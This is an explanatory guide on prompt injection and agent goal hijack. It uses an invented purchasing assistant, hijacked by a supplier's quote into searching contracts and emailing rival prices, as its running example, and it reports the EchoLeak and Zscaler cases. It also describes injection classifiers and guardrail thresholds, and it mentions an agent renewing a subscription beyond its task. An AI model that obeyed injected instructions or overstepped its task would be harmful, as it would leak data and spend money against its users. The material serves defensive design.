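# Prompt injection and agent goal hijack: checking inputs, retrieved text and outputs, and stopping the agent by rule

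## What prompt injection does to an AI agent

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. Someone may type the text to the model, or plant it in a web page, document or email that the model will read while it works. An injected chatbot gives a bad answer, but an injected AI agent can do more damage because it can take actions. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools (send an email, query a database, pay an invoice) and act on the results. A goal hijack occurs when an injection makes the agent pursue an attacker's aim instead of its user's.

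OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In August 2026 its list for language-model applications put prompt injection first for the third year in a row. On recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach the public databases. That explanation is plausible but hard to check, so the first place rests on practitioners' judgement, though there is much less doubt about how prompt injection works.

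### The agent loop

Consider a purchasing assistant, an invented agent in a company's purchasing department. It can open the quotes that suppliers send in, search a folder of the company's contracts, send email and file an order. A buyer hands it three quotes for the same batch of laptops and asks for a comparison of price, delivery and warranty. She asks for nothing else. The run then goes like this:

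1. The software starts with the system prompt, standing text in which the developer states the agent's job and describes each tool.
2. The software adds the buyer's message.
3. The software sends all of this to the model, and the model outputs text. The output is either an answer for the buyer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments (open the file with the first quote, for instance).
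4. The software carries out the tool call. The model has no access of its own to files or mail.
5. The software appends the tool result, here the text of the quote, to everything so far and sends the whole to the model again. That begins the next turn.

The loop ends when the model outputs an answer with no tool call, or when the software reaches a limit on turns. The model retains nothing between turns, so the software sends it the whole accumulated text, called the context, each time. A sentence that came in with the third quote is therefore still in the context two turns later, when the model outputs a call to the email tool.

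*AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, writes one step of this loop as a function:

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\rm sys}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t)$$

$T_t$ is the tool call at step $t$, $\mathcal{A}$ the agent, $I_{\rm sys}$ the system prompt, $I_u$ the user's message, $H_{t-1}$ the history up to the previous step and $C_t$ the content retrieved from outside. The supplier who wrote the third quote cannot change the system prompt or the tools, but he wrote part of $C_t$. $T_t$ has to depend on $C_t$ because the assistant must use the quotes to compare them.

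### No enforced boundary between instructions and data

Before text reaches the model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. In the usual arrangement described by *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), the software joins system instructions, user requests and retrieved material into a single sequence, and the model applies the same learned function to every token in it. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token.

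The sequence does carry labels. Each model has a chat template, a format fixed in training that wraps the system prompt, the user's message and the tool results in special tokens marking their roles. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that these tokens differ substantially from one model family to the next. Models learn something close to obeying text labelled "system" or "user" and only reading text labelled "tool". But the labels are themselves tokens, and their effect on the output depends on training, so they don't enforce that separation.

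*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) examines possible ways to draw a firmer boundary between instructions and data. A model encodes each token's position, but position doesn't reliably show who wrote the token. Role markers can be forged because they belong to the same vocabulary as the rest of the text. However, careful software can prevent literal forgery by refusing to encode reserved markers that appear inside a document.

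*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives a reason to think this is not enough. Its experiment wrapped the same content in each role's tags in turn and used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to find which role the model registered. Across four model architectures and every layer, a passage's style determined the role the probes found. The tags gave no reliable boundary, so the weakness remains even when nobody has forged a tag.

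Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL. If the visitor types SQL into a field meant for a name, the database runs it. Willison (2022) drew the parallel in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the blog post that gave prompt injection its name. Developers were building applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 the same way, by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string.

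Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the visitor's input separately, as a value for the placeholder. The engine never interprets that value as a command. Willison hoped for a model that would also take instructions and data as separate parameters, but OpenAI already had one, and injection through the data input still worked. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that the parameterised fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

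The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in December 2025 and called comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, worries that engineers who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Parameterised queries enforce this existing distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

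David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone manipulates into using privileges they don't have themselves. The purchasing assistant, for instance, can open the contracts folder that the supplier cannot. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce how often the confusion happens and how much harm it does.

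David C forecasts that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, but some architectural work is evidence against that. The ASIDE design gives instruction tokens and data tokens different internal representations from the first layer on, and *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* counts this as the kind of separation that a document's author cannot forge. An unforgeable label is still useful only if the model acts on it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the open problem is making such labels effective "rather than merely decorative".

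*Trustworthy Agentic AI* claims only that training alone cannot give a deterministic guarantee against text that an attacker has chosen, and David C grants that marking external text as data makes injection harder. Developers should still use these weaker defences to make injection less likely, but they have to build the rest of the system as though an injection will sometimes work.

### Direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaking and goal hijack

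Direct injection is prompt injection that arrives in the user's own message, whether or not anyone intended it. The examples that Willison wrote about in 2022 were of this kind. Riley Goodside had given GPT-3 a passage to translate that contained an instruction to drop the translation and print something else, and the model followed it. The attacker is usually the user, but an attacker can also plant the text in a website snippet that an unsuspecting user copies and pastes into the chat. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also counts input that changes the model's behaviour by accident as direct injection.

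Indirect injection is prompt injection placed in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page, document or tool result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but they considered an attacker who has no access to the system and writes something it is likely to retrieve. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. In these and other demonstrations, some on applications they had built themselves on GPT-4, injected text could control whether and how an application called other services. They compared a model processing untrusted retrieved text to a computer executing arbitrary code.

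This route is more troubling for an agent because it can work even when everyone with authority over the run behaves properly. In the NCSC's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and one CV contains a request, in hidden text, to approve it, though neither the recruiter nor the developer has done anything unusual.

Jailbreaking has no settled meaning. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01* used it as another name for direct injection. The 2025 version defines it as a form of prompt injection in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as different techniques. The 2025 definition is the most useful for someone building an agent because it specifies that a jailbreak targets behaviour instilled by safety training, typically the refusal to produce harmful content. An injection in a supplier's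 quote may not need to overcome that training, because looking up a contract and sending an email are ordinary office tasks that a model may carry out even if it refuses every dangerous request.

A goal hijack is an outcome that either kind of injection can cause. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) puts hijacks and injections in separate classes largely for this reason, treating the hijack as a threat to the agent's objective and the injections as threats to its reasoning and planning. The phrase "goal hijack" is older than today's agents. Greshake and colleagues credit earlier work by Perez and others with prompts that hijacked the goal of GPT-3, at a time when a hijack meant little more than a wrong answer.

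OWASP considered agents different enough to need their own list, and released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The first entry is ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, which the press release apparently calls "Agent Behavior Hijacking". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates the entry with EchoLeak, an attack that made an office assistant leak data.

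*Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents*, the developer Velida's account of applying the entry to his own health-data agent, explains the entry's reasoning. An agent cannot reliably tell its instructions from related content, so an attacker can manipulate its objectives, its choice of tasks or the path of its decisions. The attacker can use prompts, deceptive tool outputs, messages from other agents or poisoned data, and can work gradually over many turns. The damage spreads beyond one answer because every later step follows from the altered goal.

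### The purchasing assistant, turn by turn

Suppose the third supplier has added instructions to its quote for any software that reads the file. The instructions are to search the company's contracts with the other two suppliers and email their prices to an address that the third supplier controls.

1. The context holds the system prompt and the buyer's request. The model outputs a call to open the first quote, and the software appends the text.
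2. The same happens with the second quote.
3. The model calls for the third quote. The software appends the whole file, passage included. The buyer would notice nothing odd if she were watching, since opening the quotes is what she asked for.
4. The context now contains two requests, the buyer's and the supplier's. The model may ignore the supplier's, in which case the story ends with a comparison. If the injection succeeds, the model outputs a call to search the contracts folder. The call is well formed and the developer gave the agent this tool, so the software runs it and appends the rivals' prices.
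5. The model outputs a call to the email tool, with the supplier's address and the prices in the body. The software sends the message. This is an effect step, one that changes or discloses something outside the agent, and the company cannot take it back.
6. The model outputs the comparison. It may well be accurate. The buyer reads it and moves on to something else.

All three quotes are untrusted text, meaning text in the context whose author has no authority to instruct the agent, even though the first two suppliers didn't try to instruct it. No single tool call in the run is wrong in itself. If the buyer had asked how the new quotes compare with what the company pays now, the contracts search at turn 4 would have been right. The search is out of place only when compared with her request, so a check that looks at the call alone has little evidence that anything is wrong.

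The passage could also have contained a less conspicuous instruction. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes control-flow hijacking, where the attacker chooses the agent's actions, from outcome manipulation, where the attacker leaves the task unchanged but alters its result. In the paper's example, a shopper wants a watch from a well-known brand, but a seller's injection makes the agent buy a copy from a less reputable one. In the purchasing case, the third supplier would ask only for a favourable ranking. The agent would open three files and write a comparison, as requested, without searching the contracts or sending an email. The only sign of the attack would be a comparison that favoured the third supplier more than its prices justified.

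### Guardrails, workflow graphs and safe-stops

A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects text or a tool call and returns a verdict. Many guardrails are classifiers, models that score text for signs of injection and flag it if the score is above a threshold. An intervention is a verdict that the text or action must not go through unchanged. A workflow graph is the agent's program written as steps (nodes) and the permitted transitions between them (edges). A safe-stop is a transition, fixed in code, that ends or suspends the run after an intervention, regardless of the model's output.

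A classifier's verdict is probabilistic, but the response to it can be a fixed rule. If a classifier inspects the third quote before the software appends it and returns a score of 0.9 against a threshold of 0.7, that score is an estimate and can be wrong in either direction. Ordinary code then compares the two numbers and sends the agent to the safe-stop rather than to the model's next turn. A developer could instead append the quote with a warning and let the model decide what to do, but the response would then be another next-token prediction, made over a context that includes the attacker's passage.

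David C also advises using deterministic safeguards to constrain what the system can do, and one of the OWASP mitigations that Velida quotes is to "pause or block execution on any unexpected goal shift". However, only the response to the classifier's score is deterministic. If the classifier had scored the third quote at 0.4, the same code would have taken the other edge just as reliably, and the run would have continued to the contracts folder.

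## Listing what the agent reads and what it can do

If a classifier misses the passage in the third quote, the loss depends on what the purchasing assistant can do next. Before choosing any guardrail, the developer should therefore list every source of text that enters the context, everyone who can write to each source, every effect step, and the paths from the sources to the effect steps. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, similarly advises tracing how untrusted text could lead to an action and finding the separate control that would limit the damage.

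### Sources, effect steps and paths

Developers can easily miss some of the sources. Most would list the buyer's message and the quotes, but the contracts also enter the context when the assistant searches them, and suppliers' lawyers drafted parts of those contracts. Tool results can also contain a supplier's words, for example if the order system repeats a supplier's product description in its confirmation. Even the buyer's message can include a paragraph that she pasted from a supplier's email. For each source, the developer should ask who could have written any of the text, because the folder's owner may not have written all of it.

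The assistant's effect steps are sending an email, filing an order and giving its answer, which counts because the buyer will act on it. Opening a quote and searching the contracts aren't effect steps because they change nothing outside the agent, but they determine what an effect step can disclose. For example, the email tool can leak the rivals' prices only after a search has put them into the context.

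| Text the agent reads | Who can write it | What an outsider could gain through the email tool | Through the order tool | Through the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The developer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The buyer's message | The buyer, and the author of anything she pastes in | Company data | An order she didn't ask for | A biased comparison |
| Supplier quotes | Any supplier who sends one | The rivals' contract prices | An order for its own goods, or at a raised price | A ranking above its rivals |
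| Contracts folder | Company staff, and suppliers who drafted clauses | Other contracts in the folder | An order on worse terms | A false account of what the company pays now |
| Results from the email and order tools | The software behind each tool, and anyone whose text it repeats | More of the context, in a further email | A repeat order | A false report that an order went through |

Outsiders can write to four of these sources, and text from each can influence all three effect steps, which makes twelve paths. These paths exist because the software sends the whole context back to the model on every turn. Text can influence only later steps, but an agent that compares quotes has to read them first. If the developer later lets the assistant read incoming mail, that adds three more paths, open to anyone who knows the address. OpenAI advises teams to record what should trigger a fresh review,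 and adding a tool is an obvious trigger.

The developer should keep a path on the list even if the supplier is unlikely to know about it. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover system prompts and tool descriptions, according to an article on OWASP's 2026 list that SC Media produced with the project behind that list.

### What a hijack can achieve

The table lists losses. To choose checks, the developer also needs to know what a hijack looks like among the agent's tool calls. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, a defence that compares each call with a plan made from the user's request alone, write an action as a pair $a = (t, v)$, where $t$ is the tool and $v$ its arguments. They separate two kinds of attack:

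- In Type I, unauthorised tool invocation, the agent calls a tool that the user's request does not imply. Their example is a user who asks for a summary of an email and an agent that sends one.
- In Type II, intent deviation, the agent calls the right tool with arguments that conflict with the request. The user asks it to delete a temporary folder, and it deletes a system folder.

The contracts search and the email to the third supplier are both Type I, since the buyer asked only for a comparison. If she instead asked the assistant to order 40 laptops from the cheapest supplier, and an injection raised the number to 400, the attack would be Type II, because the order tool is the right one and only the number is wrong.

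Type II is harder to define for this assistant than for Gong and Deng's file-deleting agent. They assume that retrieved content should not influence the agent's decisions in a harmless run. But to order from the cheapest supplier, this assistant must take the supplier's name and price from the quotes, so both correct and manipulated arguments can come from untrusted text. A check would have to distinguish the arguments the buyer fixed herself (the quantity) from those she left to the quotes (the supplier and the price).

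Russinovich (2026) ranks the attacker's objectives by severity in *CounterSteer*, which presents a defence that adjusts a model's internal state while the model reads tool results. The most serious is tool hijack, in which the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, with content the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the legitimate tool but puts the attacker's content into an argument the attacker targeted. These two roughly match Gong and Deng's two types. Russinovich also reports contamination, in which injected text leaks into some other legitimate call that the attacker did not target, but he never counts it as compromise.

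That is a sensible rule for scoring a defence, but a developer should still ask who or what reads the contaminated call. Suppose the buyer wants the comparison emailed to her manager, and a sentence of the supplier's injection ends up in the message. The manager will probably find it odd and delete it, but if another agent processes the manager's mail, the sentence becomes an indirect injection against that agent.

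The severity ranking reflects how much of the call the attacker controls, not how much the company loses. An order for 400 laptops counts as parameter manipulation and could cost far more than a tool hijack that looks up one contract. The distinction is still useful because the same defence may not work equally well on both. Russinovich found that CounterSteer largely neutralised tool hijack but only reduced parameter manipulation.

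Gong and Deng's experiment also gives a reason not to treat searches as harmless. They ran InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases against agents with tools, on an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Without their defence, attacks aimed at direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, succeeded in 56.90% of cases, and attacks aimed at stealing data succeeded in 88.67%. Both rates are inflated because Gong and Deng had told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool's output. They attribute the difference between the rates to safety training, which seems to make the model more cautious about high-stakes tools than about queries such as searching emails, but they didn't test this explanation separately. If they are right, the model's own caution is weakest at the contracts search, the step that makes the leak possible.

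Some failures look like injections but result from the user's own request. If the buyer writes "follow the ordering instructions in the quote", she has delegated authority to the supplier. Russinovich puts such cases outside CounterSteer's scope because obeying the document is arguably correct behaviour. The developer has to decide whether a buyer may delegate that much authority, and to whom.

Neither classification covers every path in the table. Gong and Deng leave out attacks that alter only the agent's text, arguing that unauthorised actions carry a much higher risk of irreversible damage. That is reasonable when nobody relies on the text, but the buyer does, so the list for the purchasing assistant needs a class for altered answers, such as a comparison biased towards the third supplier.

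The list also needs to cover instructions that persist. The assistant described so far keeps nothing between runs, but suppose the developer adds a memory file where it saves notes for later runs. An injection in the third quote makes it save a note that the supplier who sent the quote is the company's preferred one. A month later another buyer asks for a comparison, and the software loads the note into the context. A check on the new quotes would find nothing because none of them contains an injection. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, makes the same point about document stores that an agent searches, where a saved injection affects every later interaction that reads it. OpenAI lists context and memory poisoning as a separate class of failure, whose influence can spread across users as well as tasks.

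In the table, memory would be both a source and an effect step. Saving a note makes a change that outlasts the run, and loading it can bring in text from anyone whose words the agent has read. The column for who can write to memory would have to include every supplier who has sent a quote since the agent began saving notes.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

Twelve paths are too many to treat as equally urgent. OpenAI offers three measures for assessing an agent:

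- The reachable surface is everything open to the agent: data, systems, possible actions, and the places it can send things to.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the security controls have been enforced.
- The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish doing before it needs an independent decision from someone or something else.

The purchasing assistant as built can read the quotes and the whole contracts folder, send email to any address, and place any order that the order system accepts. It has no controls yet, so its effective blast radius is all the harm this access allows. Its maximum completed effect is either disclosing every supplier's prices or placing the largest order the system will take, and the company has to judge which is worse.

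Now suppose the company requires the buyer to approve any email to an outside address and a manager to approve any order above €5,000. The reachable surface is unchanged, since the agent can still search every contract and request any email or order. The agent can also still spend more than €5,000 without approval, because the threshold applies to each order separately. Twenty orders of €4,900 come to €98,000, and none would need the manager's approval. Under OpenAI's definition, the maximum completed effect includes all twenty, because no independent decision interrupts them. To bring it down to €5,000, the company would need a limit on the total.

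Even with that limit, the assistant could bias the comparison or send contract prices to a colleague who shouldn't see them, since an internal email needs no approval. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approval can limit what the agent sends, but it does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or block disclosure by another permitted path.

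Asking the same model whether its email looks right adds little as an independent check, because its context still contains the supplier's passage. The buyer's approval is independent if she sees the recipient and the full text, but not if the screen shows only "send comparison?", because then she can't judge what she is approving.

The measures also apply when nobody is attacking. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The company may permit both the vendor and the amount, in which case a limit on the amount would not stop the renewal. But signing a contract has legal consequences and was never part of the task.

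OpenAI gives no scale or units for any of the three, so two teams could assess the same agent differently. The maximum completed effect is probably the most useful, because the developer has to name one concrete outcome and the control that prevents anything worse. The developer can then reduce that effect by adding a decision point or removing a permission.

### Attacks found so far

EchoLeak is the best-known case of an indirect injection against a commercial office assistant. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's email and files, and it became public in June 2025 (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker only had to send the employee an email. When she later asked Copilot about her work, its retrieval system could bring that email into the context alongside internal documents. The injected text could then make the model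 put internal data in a web address in its answer, and the employee's software would contact that address without a click, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

The attack needed no email tool or other tool for sending data, because the effect step was the display of the answer. A developer who lists only tool calls would miss this path, so the purchasing assistant's list should record whether the buyer's screen loads external images or links. Invicti notes that OWASP's 2026 list now explicitly covers this route under improper output handling.

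Evidence from July 2026 shows attackers trying to reach agents through the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns documented by ThreatLabz, the research group of the security company Zscaler. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results and put instructions where software would read them but people would not. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It told agents working on coding tasks that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

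Zscaler then ran its own agent against the sites with 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the imitation of DeBank legitimate, but no model did once Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

The websites were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, and Mascellino doesn't describe any payment by an agent in actual use. The tests show that some models would pay, but not how often agents visit such pages, how many of those agents can spend money, or how much the attackers earned. Zscaler sells security products and may benefit from alarming results, but it reported that 22 of the 26 models refused to pay.

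The two campaigns belong to different classes of hijack. The false documentation was meant to make an agent spend money that its coding task did not call for, and the imitation of DeBank was meant to alter an answer. Few companies would require approval for a $3 payment, so a control based only on payment size would probably let it through. The DeBank result suggests that a trusted source can help against altered answers. For the purchasing assistant, that source might be a list of approved suppliers that no supplier can edit.

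### Why OWASP's voters and its incident data disagree

Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications. The incident record behind that ranking is thin, which fits the small number of cases above. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a security vendor that interviewed the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson. Classifiers then identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort into categories.

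The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leaders' reason, that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement. A simple calculation shows how strongly this favours the vote. Suppose both inputs ran from 0 to 1, and prompt injection scored 1 in the vote and 0 on incidents. Its total would be 0.75. A rival with a perfect incident score would need a vote score $v$ such that

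$$0.75v + 0.25 > 0.75,$$

or $v > 2/3$. An entry that voters rated in the middle could not overtake prompt injection however many incidents it had. (The scale is invented and only the weights are OWASP's.) First place therefore mostly records what practitioners believe.

By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record and rose from ninth to seventh. Excessive agency, where a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third with support from both the vote and the incident record. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's (2026) announcement that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on this risk.

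OWASP credits the gap over prompt injection to defenders' efforts, and calls this a "defense effect". Invicti goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working. The count is a total across all applications and can't show that by itself, because a lack of interest among attackers would also produce few incidents. Comparing well-defended applications with poorly defended ones would help to separate the two explanations.

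Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects what has caused harm. He is right, but the data measures harm imperfectly, because a vulnerability database records only flaws that someone found and reported. EchoLeak has an entry although Microsoft knew of no victims, whereas a company whose internal agent leaked its contract prices might never report the leak or even notice it. The buyer in the earlier example received an accurate comparison and had no reason to investigate.

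Classification could lower the count further. If a hijacked assistant emails contract prices to a supplier, the incident began with prompt injection, but someone could just as well file it under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency, particularly if the report describes the leak but not its cause.

Practitioners may also overestimate the danger. Wilson, who co-led the project, is an executive at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*), and many people who work on a threat every day have reasons to rate it highly. They could still be right, and they may have seen attempts that no public database contains.

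The incident record is probably too incomplete to show that prompt injection is rare, and the vote doesn't show how often it succeeds. Both are also a poor guide to the purchasing assistant. The project leaders say the list covers a model used as a component inside an application, and that once the model can call tools and take actions with consequences, the risk belongs on OWASP's separate list for agents. A developer can't get a probability of attack from either source, but the paths in the table don't depend on one. The agreement over excessive agency is a good reason to start with the columns for email and orders.

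## Checking what the user types

The buyer's message is the first text to enter the context that the developer doesn't control, so it is a natural place for a first guardrail. But the buyer is allowed to instruct the purchasing assistant, and nearly every message she sends will contain an instruction. A useful check has to let her ordinary requests through and flag only the messages that ask the assistant to do something she isn't authorized to request.

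### How an injection classifier reaches a verdict

An injection classifier learns from labelled examples. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained one on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, nearly all from 20 public datasets. The datasets had few injections in formats such as CSV files, so Li and Liu used a language model to write 435 more across 17 formats. They started from DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but does not write it, and adjusted its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the labels.

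The finished classifier takes a text $x$ and returns a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles the injections it learned from. The developer chooses a threshold $t$, and ordinary code flags the text when

$$s(x) \ge t.$$

The share of messages scoring 0.9 that are attacks depends partly on how often people attack the system, which the classifier cannot measure, so that share is not necessarily nine in ten.

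The scores below are invented, for six messages that the purchasing assistant might receive.

| Message | Correct verdict | $s(x)$ | $t = 0.4$ | $t = 0.7$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to compare three quotes | Pass | 0.02 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Question about how the assistant ranks suppliers | Pass | 0.45 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Request to ignore shipping costs and compare again | Pass | 0.74 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
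| Role-play meant to free the model from its rules | Flag | 0.58 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| False claim that the developer has lifted the spending limit | Flag | 0.81 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Open demand to drop every rule | Flag | 0.99 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

At a threshold of 0.4, the check catches all three attacks but stops two harmless messages. At 0.7 it misses one attack and stops one harmless message, and at 0.9 it misses two attacks but stops no harmless messages. No threshold gets all six messages right, because the harmless request about shipping scores higher than the role-play attack, and only a better classifier could change that.

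One way to choose $t$ is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, score a sample of harmless messages, and take the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a specialised version of a classifier from Meta, comes with a threshold of 0.9808, which its developers found by capping false alarms at 2% on their development data. They warn that the rate may be higher on text unlike their training data. For *PIGuard onnx*, a repackaged version of another classifier, the recommended threshold is 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. These thresholds don't transfer between classifiers or between companies' messages, so the developer of the purchasing assistant needs a sample of real messages from buyers.

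Some products give the threshold a name instead of a number. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that sorts text by its confidence that the text is harmful. At low strength, the filter blocks only text it classifies as harmful with high confidence, and at high strength it also blocks text classified with medium or low confidence. The setting is easy to misread because high strength means a low threshold.

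### Patterns, trained classifiers and model judges

The cheapest check is to have ordinary code search the input for a fixed pattern, such as a listed word or phrase. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters as free. A pattern always gives the same result on the same text, and anyone can see why it matched. But according to Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work*, the documentation of a gateway built on Amazon's guardrails, a pattern matches only the exact wording, while a filter that works by meaning can also catch paraphrases and misspellings. Patterns are better suited to things with a fixed form, such as a maximum message length or the reserved role markers of a chat template.

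Small trained classifiers handle varied wording better. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two that developers can download and run themselves, one with 86 million parameters and one with 22 million. Both label a text benign or malicious. Meta trained the larger one on English and non-English attacks, and suggests the smaller one for English text when computing power is limited.

Meta tested both Prompt Guard 2 models on a private benchmark built from different data than the training set. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless English texts, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%, according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. The first Prompt Guard caught 21.2%. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the larger model took 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller one took 19.3. Meta gives the same 92.4 milliseconds for the first Prompt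 Guard, but Li and Liu measured about 15, so developers should time the classifier on their own machines.

Microsoft and Amazon sell checks that run on their own servers. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns true or false for each kind of attack rather than a score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust. She can set it to block the message or only record the finding. Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to recording if false alarms are a problem. This stops false alarms from blocking legitimate messages, but it also lets attacks through unless her own code acts on the finding.

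Amazon's filter covers jailbreaks, prompt injections and prompt leakage, which AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines as an attempt to extract the system prompt or other confidential details. In June 2026 Amazon added an interface that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of attack and lets the developer decide how to respond. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, tried it on a handful of messages. Every score he reports is a multiple of 0.2, and if that holds generally, moving the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 would change nothing.

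Amazon also updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, so a developer's false alarm rate could change between spring and autumn even if she keeps the same threshold. AWS advises customers to keep testing.

Language support varies too. Amazon's Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. Its Standard tier covers up to 60 languages, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). Jinno's one Japanese attack scored the same as its English equivalent, but Japanese insults and threats mostly scored lower than English ones. A company whose buyers write in several languages should therefore check its threshold in each language.

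A second language model can also act as judge. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) has another model score the message from 0 to 1 and rejects it above a default of 0.8. The developer can describe what buyers are allowed to ask in the judge's prompt, whereas a small classifier would need retraining to apply those rules. But a judge is slower. In Li and Liu's test, GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds to judge each text, about 500 times as long as their own classifier, with similar accuracy. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and newer ones may be faster, but a judge still has to process a prompt and write an answer.

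Another weakness of a judge is that it is itself a language model reading the suspect text, so an injection could include an instruction to give a low score. A small classifier can misclassify a text, but it only outputs labels and was never trained to follow instructions.

Price is unlikely to be the deciding factor for checking user messages. Amazon includes prompt-attack detection in its content filters, which cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). Checking ten thousand messages of 1,000 characters would cost $1.50. The model host Groq charges $0.04 per million tokens for the larger Prompt Guard 2, so the same messages would cost roughly $0.10 at about four characters per token.

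### Splitting long messages

Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, which is less than a page of English. Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. The software can then treat the highest score as the score of the whole message:

$$s(x) = \max\{s(x_1), s(x_2), \ldots, s(x_k)\}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the segments, and one flagged segment is enough to flag the message. The segments should overlap a little, because a cut in the middle of a sentence could leave neither half looking suspicious.

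Splitting raises the number of false alarms. If each harmless segment has a 1% chance of being flagged, and the errors are independent, a harmless message of 20 segments has a chance of

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

Segments of one message tend to resemble each other, so their errors are probably not independent and the real figure is likely lower. Even so, a developer who sets the threshold on short messages will see more false alarms than she expected when a buyer pastes in a long specification. She should measure the false-alarm rate on whole messages of realistic length.

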